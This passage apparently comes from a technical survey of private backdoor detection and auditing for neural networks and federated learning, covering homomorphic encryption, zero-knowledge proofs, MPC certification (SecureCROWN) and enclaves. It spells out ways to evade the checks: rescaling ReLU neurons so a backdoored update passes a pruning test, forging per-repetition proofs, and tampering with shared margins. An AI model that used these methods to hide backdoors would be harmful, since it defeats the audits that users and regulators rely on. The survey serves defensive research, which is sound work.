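where s determines how long a message can be. Because r is random, two encryptions of the same message look unrelated. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the messages, because the exponents of g add up:

E(m₁) · E(m₂) = g^(m₁+m₂) · (r₁r₂)^(n^s) mod n^(s+1).

The right-hand side is an encryption of m₁ + m₂. As a toy example, take n = 15, s = 1 and g = 16, so arithmetic wraps around at 225. Encrypting 4 with r = 2 gives 173, and encrypting 7 with r = 7 gives 133. The server multiplies these and gets 23,009, which wraps to 59. Decrypting 59 with the secret key gives 11. The real keys in the experiments had 1,024 to 4,096 bits.

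An update contains thousands or millions of numbers, and encrypting each one separately would make it much larger. Clients therefore pack the numbers side by side into one long number, leaving enough room for the sums. For example, if one client writes 12, 30 and 7 as 123007 and another writes 5, 11 and 2 as 051102, the total is 174109, which the server reads as 17, 41 and 9. For large models, the packed ciphertext is barely bigger than the original update.

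Each client gets a share of the secret key, because a server that held the whole key could decrypt every client's update. To decrypt the total, the server sends it in encrypted form to any t clients, each applies its share, and the server combines the results. A group of t − 1 malicious clients cannot decrypt anything, even with the server's help. A larger t protects privacy better, but fewer clients can drop out before decryption becomes impossible. On a laptop processor, a client could encrypt its update within seconds, and the server needed less than six minutes to decrypt the total for 100 clients.

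The server can also multiply a hidden number by a known one, by raising the ciphertext to the power of the known number. But it cannot multiply two hidden numbers or tell which is larger, and almost every backdoor test needs at least one of these operations. To find the length of an update, the server would have to square its entries. Computing FLAME's cosine distances requires multiplying entries from two clients' updates, and running a neural network requires both multiplication and comparison. With additive encryption, the server can therefore compute the sum of the updates but cannot inspect the individual updates, so the clients have to do the testing.

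### Three imaginary parties inside one client

The client needs to prove that its secret update x passes the test. Nguyen and Thai use "MPC in the head", a technique in which the client simulates a secure multi-party computation by itself.

1. The client splits x into three random-looking pieces that add up to x.
2. It simulates three parties, each holding one piece, who jointly run the test on x. It records each party's view, which consists of that party's piece and all the messages it received.
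3. It commits to the three views.
4. It feeds the commitments into a hash function, whose output is unpredictable until someone computes it. The output selects two of the three views, and the client reveals those two to the server.
5. The server checks that the two views agree about the messages the parties exchanged, and that both end with the test passing.

The simulated protocol guarantees that two parties cannot work out x without the third, so the two views reveal nothing about the update.

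If x fails the test, an honest simulation ends in failure, so a cheating client has to forge part of it. At least one of the three pairs of views then contains a contradiction. The hash selects that pair with a probability of at least 1/3, so cheating succeeds at most 2/3 of the time. Repeating this λ times reduces the limit to (2/3)^λ, which is about 6% after seven repetitions and 3% after nine.

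The client must also show that it encrypted the same update it tested. It publishes a Pedersen commitment, C(x, r) = a^x · b^r, where x is the update, a and b are public, and r is a new random number. Multiplying the clients' commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their updates and the sum of their random numbers. After decrypting the total, the server checks that it matches this product. If a client tested a clean update but encrypted a different one, the check fails, but it does not identify which client was responsible.

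### Time and security

The researchers timed the proofs on a three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 93.4% accuracy. The first two rows of the table are their measurements. The other two are estimates based on the assumption that each repetition takes as long as in the 3% test.

| Chance of cheating | Repetitions | Client's time to build the proof | Server's time to check 100 clients |
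|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 7 | just over 5 minutes | – |
| 3% | 9 | about 7 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 69 | about 54 minutes | about 27 minutes |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 219 | about 2.8 hours | about 1.4 hours |

A 3% error is too high when an attacker can try again in every round. Reducing it to 2⁻⁴⁰, roughly one in a trillion, would take clients almost an hour per round on a network that is tiny by current standards. The time also grows with the number of validation images, because each repetition runs the network on all of them.

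The published algorithm doesn't achieve even these error rates. It computes a separate hash for each repetition, from that repetition's commitments alone, so a cheating client can work on one repetition at a time. If the hash selects the contradictory pair, the client restarts that repetition with new random numbers. Each repetition takes 1.5 attempts on average, so the client can forge all 69 in about 104 attempts.

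The usual remedy is to compute a single hash from the commitments of all the repetitions, so that the client has to be lucky in all of them at once. The client can still retry in private, and one graphics card can compute a trillion hashes in less than a day. If the server chooses the views after receiving the commitments, 69 repetitions are enough. Otherwise, the design needs settings like those in the last row of the table.

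### Passing the test does not show that an update is clean

Nguyen and Thai base their test on one step of a method for repairing backdoored models. Backdoors often use neurons that are nearly inactive on ordinary inputs, so the method removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data falls too far. In the test, the client finds the neuron with the lowest average activation on the validation data, removes it and measures accuracy again. The test returns 1 if accuracy has dropped by a set threshold, and 0 otherwise.

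The paper contradicts itself about what these results mean. In its description of the algorithm, 1 means the model is backdoored, but in Theorem 3 it means the model is clean. The journal version, Nguyen and Thai (2024), has the same contradiction. The theorem almost certainly gives the intended meaning, because the proof system accepts updates that return 1. The reasoning is that if even the least active neuron matters for accuracy, no idle neurons are left to hold a backdoor. A programmer who followed the description instead would accept the updates that should be rejected under the theorem.

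Even on the intended reading, the test would reject many honest updates, because a clean network with even one idle neuron would fail. Ordinary networks contain idle neurons, and the repair method depends on this, since the first neurons it removes usually affect neither accuracy nor the backdoor. Clients could prune their networks before testing them, but Nguyen and Thai prune a neuron by setting its weights to zero. Unless the test skips these zeroed neurons, one of them will count as the least active, removing it will change nothing, and the network will fail again.

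An attacker, however, can pass the test easily. The MNIST network uses ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the attacker divides a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplies its outgoing weights by 1,000, the network computes the same function, but that neuron's activation is a thousand times smaller. The attacker can do this to a neuron that matters for accuracy so that it ranks as the least active. If idle neurons still rank lower, the attacker can raise their biases and cut their outgoing connections, which makes them active without affecting the output. Removing the least active neuron then lowers accuracy, and the network passes with its backdoor intact.

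This argument is based on the network's arithmetic rather than an experiment. Averaging the altered weights with other clients' weights might also interfere with the backdoor, although the attacker only has to rescale one neuron enough to put it last. Even so, Theorem 3 is false as a general claim, because it assumes that backdoor neurons are always less active than useful ones. The evaluation does not test this assumption, because it includes no backdoor attack. It reports accuracy of 86.6% and 92.5% on two further image datasets, which suggests that the system does little harm to training.

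Nguyen and Thai acknowledge that the proof system protects only as well as the test it runs. The system doesn't depend on this particular test, so a better detector could replace it, though that would take more computation. Detectors that compare clients' updates, such as FLAME's clustering, would not work because each client has only its own update.

### Who chooses the validation data

Nguyen and Thai do not say who supplies the validation data. If clients choose their own, a malicious client can pick images that let its update pass the backdoor test. If the server sends out the images in advance, the client can design its update to pass on those images.

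*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that in other kinds of private audit, a model provider who knew the audit data in advance could prove that a model was over 99% accurate on that data, even though it was less than 30% accurate on new data from the same source. The attack worked without breaking the cryptography. Six of the nine published audit schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks.

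Luck and colleagues recommend test data that is independent of the model and its training data. One way to ensure this is for the provider to commit to the model before the auditor draws the data. In federated learning, the server would need new labelled data in every round, because clients see the data when they build their proofs. New data also solves only part of the problem. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, even new ones, so the test still has to find signs of a backdoor inside the model.

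### Two ways the server can learn about an update

When the server checks the commitments against the total, it collects every client's random number r. This weakens the commitments, because r hides the update. A server that has r can divide b^r out of C(x, r), leaving a^x, and then try possible values of x until one fits.

How much the server can learn depends on how clients make their commitments, which the paper doesn't specify. The experiments allow three bytes for each entry of the total, so each entry of a client's update has at most about 16.8 million possible values. If clients commit to each entry separately, the server can try every value and recover the whole update. If they commit to the packed update as one number, there are far too many possibilities to search, but the server can still confirm a guess, such as whether two clients sent the same update. This is easy to fix because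 the check uses only the sum of the random numbers. Clients could encrypt those numbers and add them up in the same way as their updates.

A malicious client can cause a more serious leak by sending a random number instead of a proper ciphertext. Nguyen and Thai suggest that the server remove clients' ciphertexts from the total one by one until it can decrypt the result. But in the Damgård-Jurik scheme, almost any number decrypts to something, so the server gets a meaningless total, T, instead of an error. When it removes client 1's ciphertext and decrypts again, it gets T − x₁, where x₁ is client 1's update. Subtracting this from T reveals x₁ exactly.

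One dishonest client is therefore enough to let the server read individual updates without breaking the protocol. To prevent this, each client could also prove that its ciphertext contains the update it committed to. The server could then exclude any ciphertext without a valid proof before decrypting anything.

### What a scan under full homomorphic encryption would cost

With fully homomorphic encryption, the server could in principle run the test itself. Most current systems for language models use CKKS, a scheme that packs many numbers into each ciphertext and computes on them approximately. Each multiplication uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications, and a slow operation called bootstrapping restores it.

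*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a user encrypts a prompt, a server runs the model on the encrypted prompt, and the user decrypts the answer. In a backdoor check, the verifier would be the user and the model's owner would run the server, so the owner would never see the test prompts. The server holds the weights unencrypted, and Fan and colleagues treat them as public, so an audit would need extra protection for them. They also assume that the server follows the protocol, so a dishonest owner could run a clean model in place of the one being tested.

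Encrypted inference has quickly become faster. THOR, an earlier system, took about ten minutes to run BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut this to under half a minute on the same type of graphics processor (GPU).

| Model | System | Hardware | Time for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | THOR | one A100 | 602 seconds |
| BERT-Base | TurboFHE | one A100 | 24.6 seconds |
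| Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | THOR's method, adapted | one H100 | 1,652 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | Fan and colleagues | one H100 | 366 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | TurboFHE | one H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | TurboFHE | eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |

These figures give a rough estimate of the time and cost of running BAIT, the detector that tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a planted sentence. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens. TurboFHE takes 85.3 seconds on an RTX PRO 6000, a cheaper GPU, so trying each token once after a single prompt would take one such GPU about 127 days. At a rental price of about $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $7,600. A regulator could afford this, and the work divides easily among many GPUs. A full scan would cost many times more, because BAIT uses several prompts and follows each continuation for several tokens.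 Trigger inversion would be harder still, since it needs gradients and each step of the search depends on the previous one.

The estimate assumes unencrypted weights, which a federated server inspecting encrypted updates would not have. In *MOAI* (2026), another encrypted-inference system, multiplying by unencrypted weights accounts for about 18 of the 24 seconds that each layer of Llama-3-8B takes. If the weights were encrypted too, each of these multiplications would need an extra processing step. The server would also have to repeat the whole scan for every client in every round, which is unrealistic for a model of this size.

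Encrypted inference might also miss a backdoor. CKKS cannot directly compute functions such as exponentials and square roots, so designers replace them with polynomials that are accurate only within a chosen range. Fan and colleagues set the ranges using ordinary text and add safety margins. A trigger could still produce activations large enough to fall outside these ranges, and the encrypted model might then respond differently from the unencrypted one.

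### How far zero-knowledge audits have scaled

Zero-knowledge proofs have the opposite strengths. They show that the owner ran the right computation on the right model, but the owner normally sees the test. This matters less if the owner committed to the weights before seeing the test, because the owner can no longer change the model. The verifier still needs new test inputs for the next model, because the owner could prepare that model for the old ones.

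*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, an early general system for such audits. The model's owner commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then ask the owner to compute any function of the data and weights, and the owner returns the result with a proof. A verifier can check each proof in about 10 milliseconds. Checking the 1,020 training images of a flower classifier for copyrighted pictures cost $108. The function could be a backdoor detector, though the researchers did not try one. They also warn that ZkAudit does not protect against poisoned data.

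Their models were small image classifiers and recommendation systems. Language models are much harder because a proof has to account for every intermediate value the model computes, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains. The proof also replaces the fast, low-precision arithmetic of AI chips with exact arithmetic on large integers. One 2024 system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

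In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proving a forward pass of a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. However, each proof reveals a little about the weights, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model.

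FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, hides the weights. It proves the output of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. One H100 processes about 111 tokens per second, in windows of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks one predicted token. At that rate, 128,256 queries of one window each would take about two weeks. BAIT needs probabilities as well as the most likely token, so the proofs would have to cover more, but the amount of work would be similar.

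Two months before Solberg's paper, *Beyond Training* (2026) judged that proofs for the largest models were still orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use. That may remain true for a service that answers billions of queries, but it is too pessimistic for an audit that needs only thousands. Auditors can also save work by checking only a sample of a model's layers, as *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does, including in one run on a 70-billion-parameter model. This method can miss cheating in layers outside the sample.

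The closest match to a private backdoor test may be *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves that secret, committed weights achieve a stated score on inputs the auditor chose. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds to build and less than half a second to check. Xia and colleagues list 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and note that the figures include only the operations the system covers. An auditor who suspected a particular trigger could use such a proof to test whether the model responds to it, but not to find an unknown trigger.

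All these proofs concern a version of the model that uses only integers, and its outputs can differ from those of the version people use. Sable's integer model chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions. In FlashProve, the two versions disagreed at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. A passing result therefore applies to the deployed model only if the owner deploys the integer version.

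### Proving something simpler

Designers can also reduce the computation needed by proving a simpler statement. According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), federated systems that use zero-knowledge proofs already tend to prove lightweight statements, such as a limit on the length of an update. A strict limit would block the scaling attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, but not attacks that use small updates.

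*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) identifies a simple statement that completely rules out one type of backdoor in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people add to a public language model. A safety monitor that observes the model's internal state x only through a public matrix M cannot detect any change to x that M maps to zero, however it analyses Mx. In GPT-2, the type of monitor studied misses 640 of 768 dimensions, and an attacker can build an adapter that responds to a signal in those dimensions. Honest adapters use the same dimensions, so activity there is not evidence of a backdoor.

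Dahlem and Vieira therefore have the publisher build the adapter so that it cannot respond to these signals. An adapter multiplies x by a matrix A, then multiplies the result by a matrix B. The publisher constructs A as CM, for some matrix C. If Mx = 0, then Ax = CMx = 0, so the adapter does not respond to any signal the monitor can't detect. The publisher keeps A and C secret and proves only that A = CM. The proof is about 6 kilobytes long and takes 6.4 to 48 seconds to build and at most 0.35 seconds to check.

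Although the guarantee is exact, it does not cover backdoors in the public base model or backdoors that use signals the monitor can see but fails to recognise. It also requires B to be public. In a test on a model with half a billion parameters, the restriction barely affected the performance of honest adapters, but the effect may be different in larger models.

Formal certificates are another kind of exact statement. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, a system that lets an owner prove in zero knowledge that no small change to a given input would alter a secret network's answer.

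## SecureCROWN: certifying a secret model by two-party computation

An owner who proves a certificate in zero knowledge, as with PANDA, ordinarily has to know which input the certificate is about. SecureCROWN, a system from July 2026, hides the input as well as the model. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a model owner with secret weights and a data owner with a secret input compute the certificate together. The data owner acts as the verifier and learns the result, while the model owner learns nothing. A hospital could use this to check a company's diagnostic model on a patient's scan without the company revealing the weights or the hospital revealing the scan.

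Like PANDA's, SecureCROWN's certificate concerns robustness to small changes in the input. It does not show that the model has no backdoor, because a trigger may change a few pixels completely instead of changing all of them slightly. But the same calculation can rule out some backdoors if it uses different limits on what may change.

### Passing bounds backwards through a network

Take an image x₀ that the model correctly assigns to class y, and some other class j. The margin is the model's score for y minus its score for j, and while it stays above zero the model does not answer j. The certificate has to show that the margin stays above zero for every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. (Here ε is the size of a permitted change, not the privacy parameter.)

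If the margin were a linear function A·x + c, with one coefficient in A for each pixel, the worst case would be easy to find. An attacker would lower every pixel with a positive coefficient by ε and raise every pixel with a negative one by ε. The margin would fall to

A·x₀ + c − ε‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

A real network is not linear, because its ReLU neurons turn negative inputs into zero. CROWN, the existing method that SecureCROWN runs on secret data, deals with this by trapping each neuron between two straight lines. Suppose a neuron's input z can only lie between l and u. If l is at least zero, the neuron outputs z unchanged, and if u is at most zero, it outputs zero. In the remaining case, with slope α = u/(u − l),

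αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ α(z − l).

CROWN starts from the margin and works backwards. It replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with its lower line if the neuron raises the margin, and with its upper line if the neuron reduces it. The result is a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the layer below. Each step multiplies the current coefficients by a layer's weights W and by the slopes of the neurons beneath it:

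A_new = A · W · diag(α).

When this reaches the pixels, it gives the A and c of the formula above.

A network with one input and two neurons shows how CROWN works and where it fails. Its margin is ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) + 0.7, with x₀ = 1 and ε = 2, so x runs from −1 to 3. The input of ReLU(x + 1) runs from 0 to 4, so that neuron always outputs x + 1. The input of ReLU(x) can be negative or positive, so CROWN replaces that neuron with a line of slope 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Because the neuron raises the margin, CROWN uses the lower line, 0.75x. The bound becomes 0.75x − 0.5(x + 1) + 0.7 = 0.25x + 0.2, and the formula gives 0.25 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.25 = −0.05. The true margin never falls below 0.2, its value at x = 0. CROWN would therefore return "unknown" for a robust network, because the straight line lies below the true curve.

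These gaps add up in deeper networks. CROWN also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, which it computes by running the same backward procedure from that neuron's layer. The number of steps therefore grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Multiplying and comparing hidden numbers

To run CROWN privately, each owner splits each of its secrets into two random-looking shares and gives one to the other owner. The owners can add shared numbers without exchanging messages, as in the earlier example with Alice and Bob. To multiply them, they need a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers and their product. Suppose the owners hold shares of x = 6 and y = 7, with arithmetic wrapping around at 100.

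1. In advance, a trusted dealer picks a = 81 and b = 34 and computes their product p = 2,754, which wraps to 54. The dealer gives each party a share of a, b and p.
2. The parties compute shares of e = x − a and f = y − b, and exchange them. Both now know that e = 25 and f = 73. This tells them nothing about x and y, because a and b are random.
3. Since xy = (a + e)(b + f) = p + fa + eb + ef, and both parties know e and f, each can work out its own share of the product without further messages.

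Adding the two shares would give 54 + 5,913 + 850 + 1,825 = 8,642, which wraps to 42. In a real run, the parties keep the product in shares and continue computing. SecureCROWN does the same with 64-bit numbers, using 26 of the bits for the fraction. The parties can use each a to mask only one secret, because using it for two would reveal the difference between them.

Branching is harder. An ordinary program looks at a neuron's l and u, sees which of the three cases applies, and computes only that one. In a two-party computation neither side may learn which case applies, since that depends on both secrets. The obvious solution is to test the signs securely for each neuron, compute every case, and then select the right one. Song and colleagues use a single formula instead:

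α = ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l) + s).

The constant s, set to 0.0001, prevents division by zero. If u is negative, the numerator is zero and so is the slope. If l is positive, ReLU(−l) is zero and the slope is almost exactly 1. With l = −1 and u = 3, the formula gives 3/4.0001, which is close to the 0.75 in the example. Every neuron goes through the same steps, so the parties can process a whole layer at once. They use the same method to choose between upper and lower lines.

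The formula still needs comparisons, because computing a ReLU means testing a sign, but it puts them in a form that the parties can handle efficiently with function secret sharing. The dealer prepares a pair of keys for each comparison. Each party applies its key to a masked version of the number, and the two outputs add up to the right answer. Neither key reveals the mask. A ReLU then takes two rounds of messages and only 65 bits of traffic. The keys are much bigger, at about a kilobyte for each comparison, and can't be reused.

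Division is the other difficult operation. To compute 1/v, the parties look up a rough value w in a table and replace it with w(2 − vw), which roughly doubles the number of correct digits. For example, if the first guess for 1/4 is 0.24, one step gives 0.2496.

### Results on eight small networks

Song and colleagues tested SecureCROWN on eight fully connected networks that classify MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. The largest has ten layers of 200 neurons and just under a million weights. For each network, they drew 100 test images, kept the ones the network classified correctly, and tried several values of ε, including values where CROWN certifies only some of the images. SecureCROWN gave the same result as ordinary CROWN, "robust" or "unknown", in every case.

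| Network (layers × neurons per layer) | Online traffic | Preprocessing time | Preprocessing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 20 | 0.8 MB | 0.2 seconds | 39 MB |
| MNIST, 3 × 256 | 32 MB | 4 seconds | 1.6 GB |
| MNIST, 5 × 256 | 113 MB | 14 seconds | 5.7 GB |
| MNIST, 7 × 256 | 239 MB | 29 seconds | 11.9 GB |
| CIFAR-10, 10 × 200 | 604 MB | 71 seconds | 31 GB |

The online part took between 0.1 and 9.9 seconds for the three smallest networks, and between 151 and 200 seconds for the largest, depending on the connection. Extra bandwidth hardly helped. Delay mattered somewhat more because the parties exchange messages in many rounds (about 300 for the largest network, by the paper's formulas).

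The preprocessing depends only on the network's architecture, so the dealer can do it before the parties have chosen a query. But each query uses up its own triples and keys. For the largest network, a query about one image and one pair of classes uses 31 GB of them.

The perfect agreement with CROWN is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but the constant s means the certificate is not strictly a proof. If a neuron's input lies between 1 and 3, its slope should be 1, but the formula gives 3/3.0001. The line that should lie on or above the neuron's output then falls slightly below it, so a margin just below zero could be computed as just above zero. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fixing it to future work. In a test on the five-layer MNIST network, they raised s to 0.1, a thousand times its usual value, and none of the 100 decisions changed. A cautious data owner could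 insist on a margin well above zero, though how far above it needs to be depends on the secret weights.

Scaling to larger models is a bigger obstacle. SecureCROWN works only on fully connected ReLU networks, while image models usually rely on convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture. SecureCROWN would have to write each convolution out as an ordinary matrix. For one layer of ResNet-18, a standard image model, about 37,000 weights would become a matrix with 4.3 billion entries, and Song and colleagues expect a full run to need terabytes of traffic. Language models use attention, and researchers are still looking for good bounds for it even without encryption. The encrypted inference described earlier already handles models with eight billion parameters, so private certification is several orders of magnitude behind in model size.

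### Whom the two owners have to trust

SecureCROWN's privacy proof assumes that both parties are semi-honest. The architecture is public. The data owner sees the margin as a number instead of a yes or no, and the margins from many queries could reveal something about the weights.

The proof also assumes that the dealer does not collude with either party. The dealer never sees the weights or the image, but knows the masks. If the dealer told the data owner the mask a, the data owner could add it to e and recover a weight. In FLAME, the risk was that the two servers would pool their shares. Here the two parties have their own secrets to protect, so the risk is that the dealer helps one of them. Trusted hardware could replace the dealer, or the parties could generate the triples and keys together with a slower protocol.

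For a backdoor check, the weakest point is the assumption that both parties are semi-honest, because the model owner may be the attacker. At the end of the protocol, the model owner sends its share of the margin to the data owner, who adds the two shares together. If the model owner adds 5 to its share before sending it, the certified margin rises by 5 and the data owner cannot tell.

Protocols with malicious security prevent this by attaching a secret check value to every share, which exposes tampering. Song and colleagues estimated the extra time and traffic by writing the same algorithm in MP-SPDZ, a general toolkit for secure computation, and running it on the five-layer MNIST network. The semi-honest version took 183 seconds and 1.26 TB of traffic, and the malicious version took 586 seconds and 10.88 TB. SecureCROWN's own semi-honest protocol needs 4.3 seconds and 113 MB for the same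 task, plus the dealer's preprocessing. A malicious version designed for SecureCROWN would therefore probably need much less time and traffic than the toolkit's, but nobody has built one yet.

Even malicious security would not stop the owner from entering the weights of a different, clean model. Preventing that would require a proof that the shared weights match a commitment to the deployed model, and SecureCROWN does not include one.

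### From a robustness certificate to a backdoor certificate

The classic trigger for image models is a patch, a small square of fixed pixels that sends any image to a target class t. To rule one out, the certificate has to let the pixels inside the square take any value and keep all the others fixed. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the data owner can set the pixels in the square to 0.5 and give them a limit of 0.5, while every other pixel gets a limit of zero. The certified margin becomes

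A·x₀ + c − 0.5 · (sum of |Aᵢ| over the pixels in the square).

If this is positive for the true class y against t, nothing an attacker could draw in the square would make the model classify this image as t. A trigger that works on every image would have to work on this one, so one image is enough to rule out any such trigger for that position and target. The verifier does not have to guess what the trigger looks like.

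Song and colleagues did not try this, but the protocol would need only a small change. The data owner would share a separate limit for each pixel instead of a single ε.

The following estimates of the time and data needed are calculated, not measured. A 3×3 square fits into a 28×28 MNIST image in 26 × 26 = 676 positions. Using an image of a seven to rule out the nine other digits as targets would therefore take 9 × 676 = 6,084 queries. At about 10 seconds each, roughly the longest that SecureCROWN took on a three-layer network with 256 neurons per layer, these queries would take about 17 hours. They would also use about 200 GB of traffic and 10 TB of preprocessing data, which the dealer would need another seven hours to produce. Ruling out seven as a target would require an image of a different digit and 676 more queries.

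A better design could reduce this considerably. The bounds on the hidden neurons depend on the image and the position but not on the target, so the nine targets could share most of the computation. The verifier could also use 4×4 squares, each of which covers four positions of a 3×3 patch. That would cut the 676 positions to 169, if the bounds are still tight enough for the larger square.

Loose bounds can make the certified margin negative even when no patch would fool the model, as in the example with two neurons. The verdict is then "unknown", which is not evidence of a backdoor. The verifier can try again with another image, since a certificate for any image is enough.

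### What formal verification has achieved without privacy

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) used the same reasoning on models whose weights they could see. For each position and target, their program goes through a set of images and computes bounds with DeepPoly, a method closely related to CROWN. As soon as it finds an image that no patch at that position can make the model classify as the target, it moves on to the next position.

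If it finds no such image, the program checks whether a single patch could work on all the images at once. For example, changing the model's output on one image might require a pixel to be brighter than 0.8, while another image requires the same pixel to be darker than 0.3. No patch can satisfy both, so the position is safe even though each image is vulnerable by itself. Adding this step to SecureCROWN would be difficult, because the parties would have to run a constraint solver on secret numbers.

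Pham and Sun tested 51 clean networks with 3×3 patches and 100 MNIST images. With ten targets per network, they verified 455 of the 510 cases, or 89%. These included all the cases for the six largest networks, three of which were convolutional. In the other 55 cases, either the bounds were too loose or a trigger existed that the program failed to find. The average time per target ranged from 14 seconds to almost six hours, so verification is slow on small models even without encryption.

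They also trained 45 networks on poisoned data. The backdoor worked properly in 33 of them, and the program recovered the exact white square they had planted for all 33, taking about 50 seconds on average. This was a fairly easy test, because they ran it only on images where the trigger was known to work.

A certificate from one image rules out only triggers that never fail. An attacker would be satisfied with a trigger that works on 95% of images, so Pham and Sun added a statistical test. A trigger that works on at least 90% of images will work on all five images in a random batch at least 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. They repeatedly draw batches of five images, and if they can verify clearly more than 41% of the batches, such a trigger is very unlikely to exist. In one example, one target took 95 batches and another took 188.

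With these settings, they verified all ten targets for three of six networks and nine targets for a fourth, within time limits of two to ten hours. When they lowered the required accuracy to 80%, the program found working triggers for two targets in a network they had trained on clean data. These look like the "natural trojans" that Reese and colleagues found in TrojAI's clean models.

A private check could use a simpler rule. If a trigger works on 90% of images, then at most 10% of images can earn a certificate against it. The chance that three random images in a row all earn one is at most 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Certifying three random images for each position and target would therefore exclude such triggers with 99.9% confidence, at three times the cost of using one image. Excluding a trigger that works only half the time would take ten images. (These figures are again calculations.)

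The rule is valid only if the model's owner has not trained the backdoor to fail on the chosen images. Hiding the images with SecureCROWN would make the verdict more reliable as well as protect the data owner's privacy.

Some triggers work only on images from one class, such as a patch that affects only stop signs. To rule these out, the verifier needs a certified image from every class for every target. For MNIST, that means 90 pairs of classes and 60,840 queries, which take about a week at 10 seconds each.

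### Tighter bounds, and a limit on what they can do

Later methods make better use of the fact that one trigger has to work on many images. In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) compute a linear bound for each image in terms of a change that all the images share, then use integer programming to look for the shared change that defeats the most images. This gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the batch, which they extend to new images with a statistical allowance. Their certificates cover triggers that alter every pixel slightly, but not patches with arbitrary contents. In *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, Banerjee and Singh (2024) get more precise results by tracking how the network's runs on different images are related at every layer.

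Branch and bound can also tighten loose bounds, by splitting a hard problem into easier ones. In the example with two neurons, a verifier could treat x < 0 and x ≥ 0 separately. ReLU(x) is linear in each half, so the verifier finds a minimum margin of 0.2 in both and no longer returns a false "unknown". Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split on the difference between a neuron's values in two runs of the network. On 817 problems, none about backdoors, this solved more cases than splitting on single neurons. A private version would have the branching problem again, because the best place to split depends on the secret weights.

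Tighter bounds cannot eliminate every "unknown". Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that deciding whether a patch trigger exists is harder, in the worst case, than certifying robustness. Certifying robustness means showing that a property holds for all inputs in some set. Deciding whether a trigger exists means determining whether there is a patch that makes the model assign the target label to every input carrying it. This combination of "exists" and "all" puts the problem one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems (it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, while robustness certification is co-NP-complete). Unless that hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt, no method can settle every case with a polynomial number of robustness queries.

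The 6,084-query check is a method of this kind, so it would be inconclusive for some networks even if every bound were exact. But the result concerns the worst case, and Pham and Sun's 89% suggests that ordinary small networks are often much easier to check.

Wurm's proof applies to triggers whose pixels take a limited number of values, as in a real image file. A search that lets pixels vary continuously can find "triggers" that no real image could contain, and Wurm suggests that this may explain some false alarms from trigger inversion. Continuous values do not make a certificate wrong, because a proof that covers every value between 0 and 1 also covers the 256 brightness levels of a real image. At worst, the result is occasionally "unknown" when it didn't need to be.

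Patch certificates also miss triggers that are not patches. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that certified robustness does not protect against semantic or physical triggers, such as the racing stripes in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, which can appear anywhere on a car and at any size. Other attackers blend a faint pattern into the whole image. Pham and Sun expect their method to handle blending if the verifier knows how strong it is, but the bounds may well be too loose to certify anything when a trigger can alter every pixel.

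## Backdoor checks and audits inside secure hardware: CrowdGuard and Attestable Audits

SecureCROWN needs gigabytes of data to certify one image on a small network. An enclave avoids this overhead by protecting the secrets with hardware instead of cryptography. The verifier can therefore use almost any backdoor detector without redesigning it for encrypted arithmetic.

### How a check runs inside an enclave

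*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for an owner with a secret model and a verifier with a secret test. It works roughly as follows.

1. The enclave boots from a software image that both parties have approved. The hardware computes hashes of the software, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a single byte. For its Nitro enclaves, Amazon's cloud division AWS lists separate hashes for the whole image, the operating system's kernel and the application.
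2. The enclave generates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but the private key never leaves the enclave.
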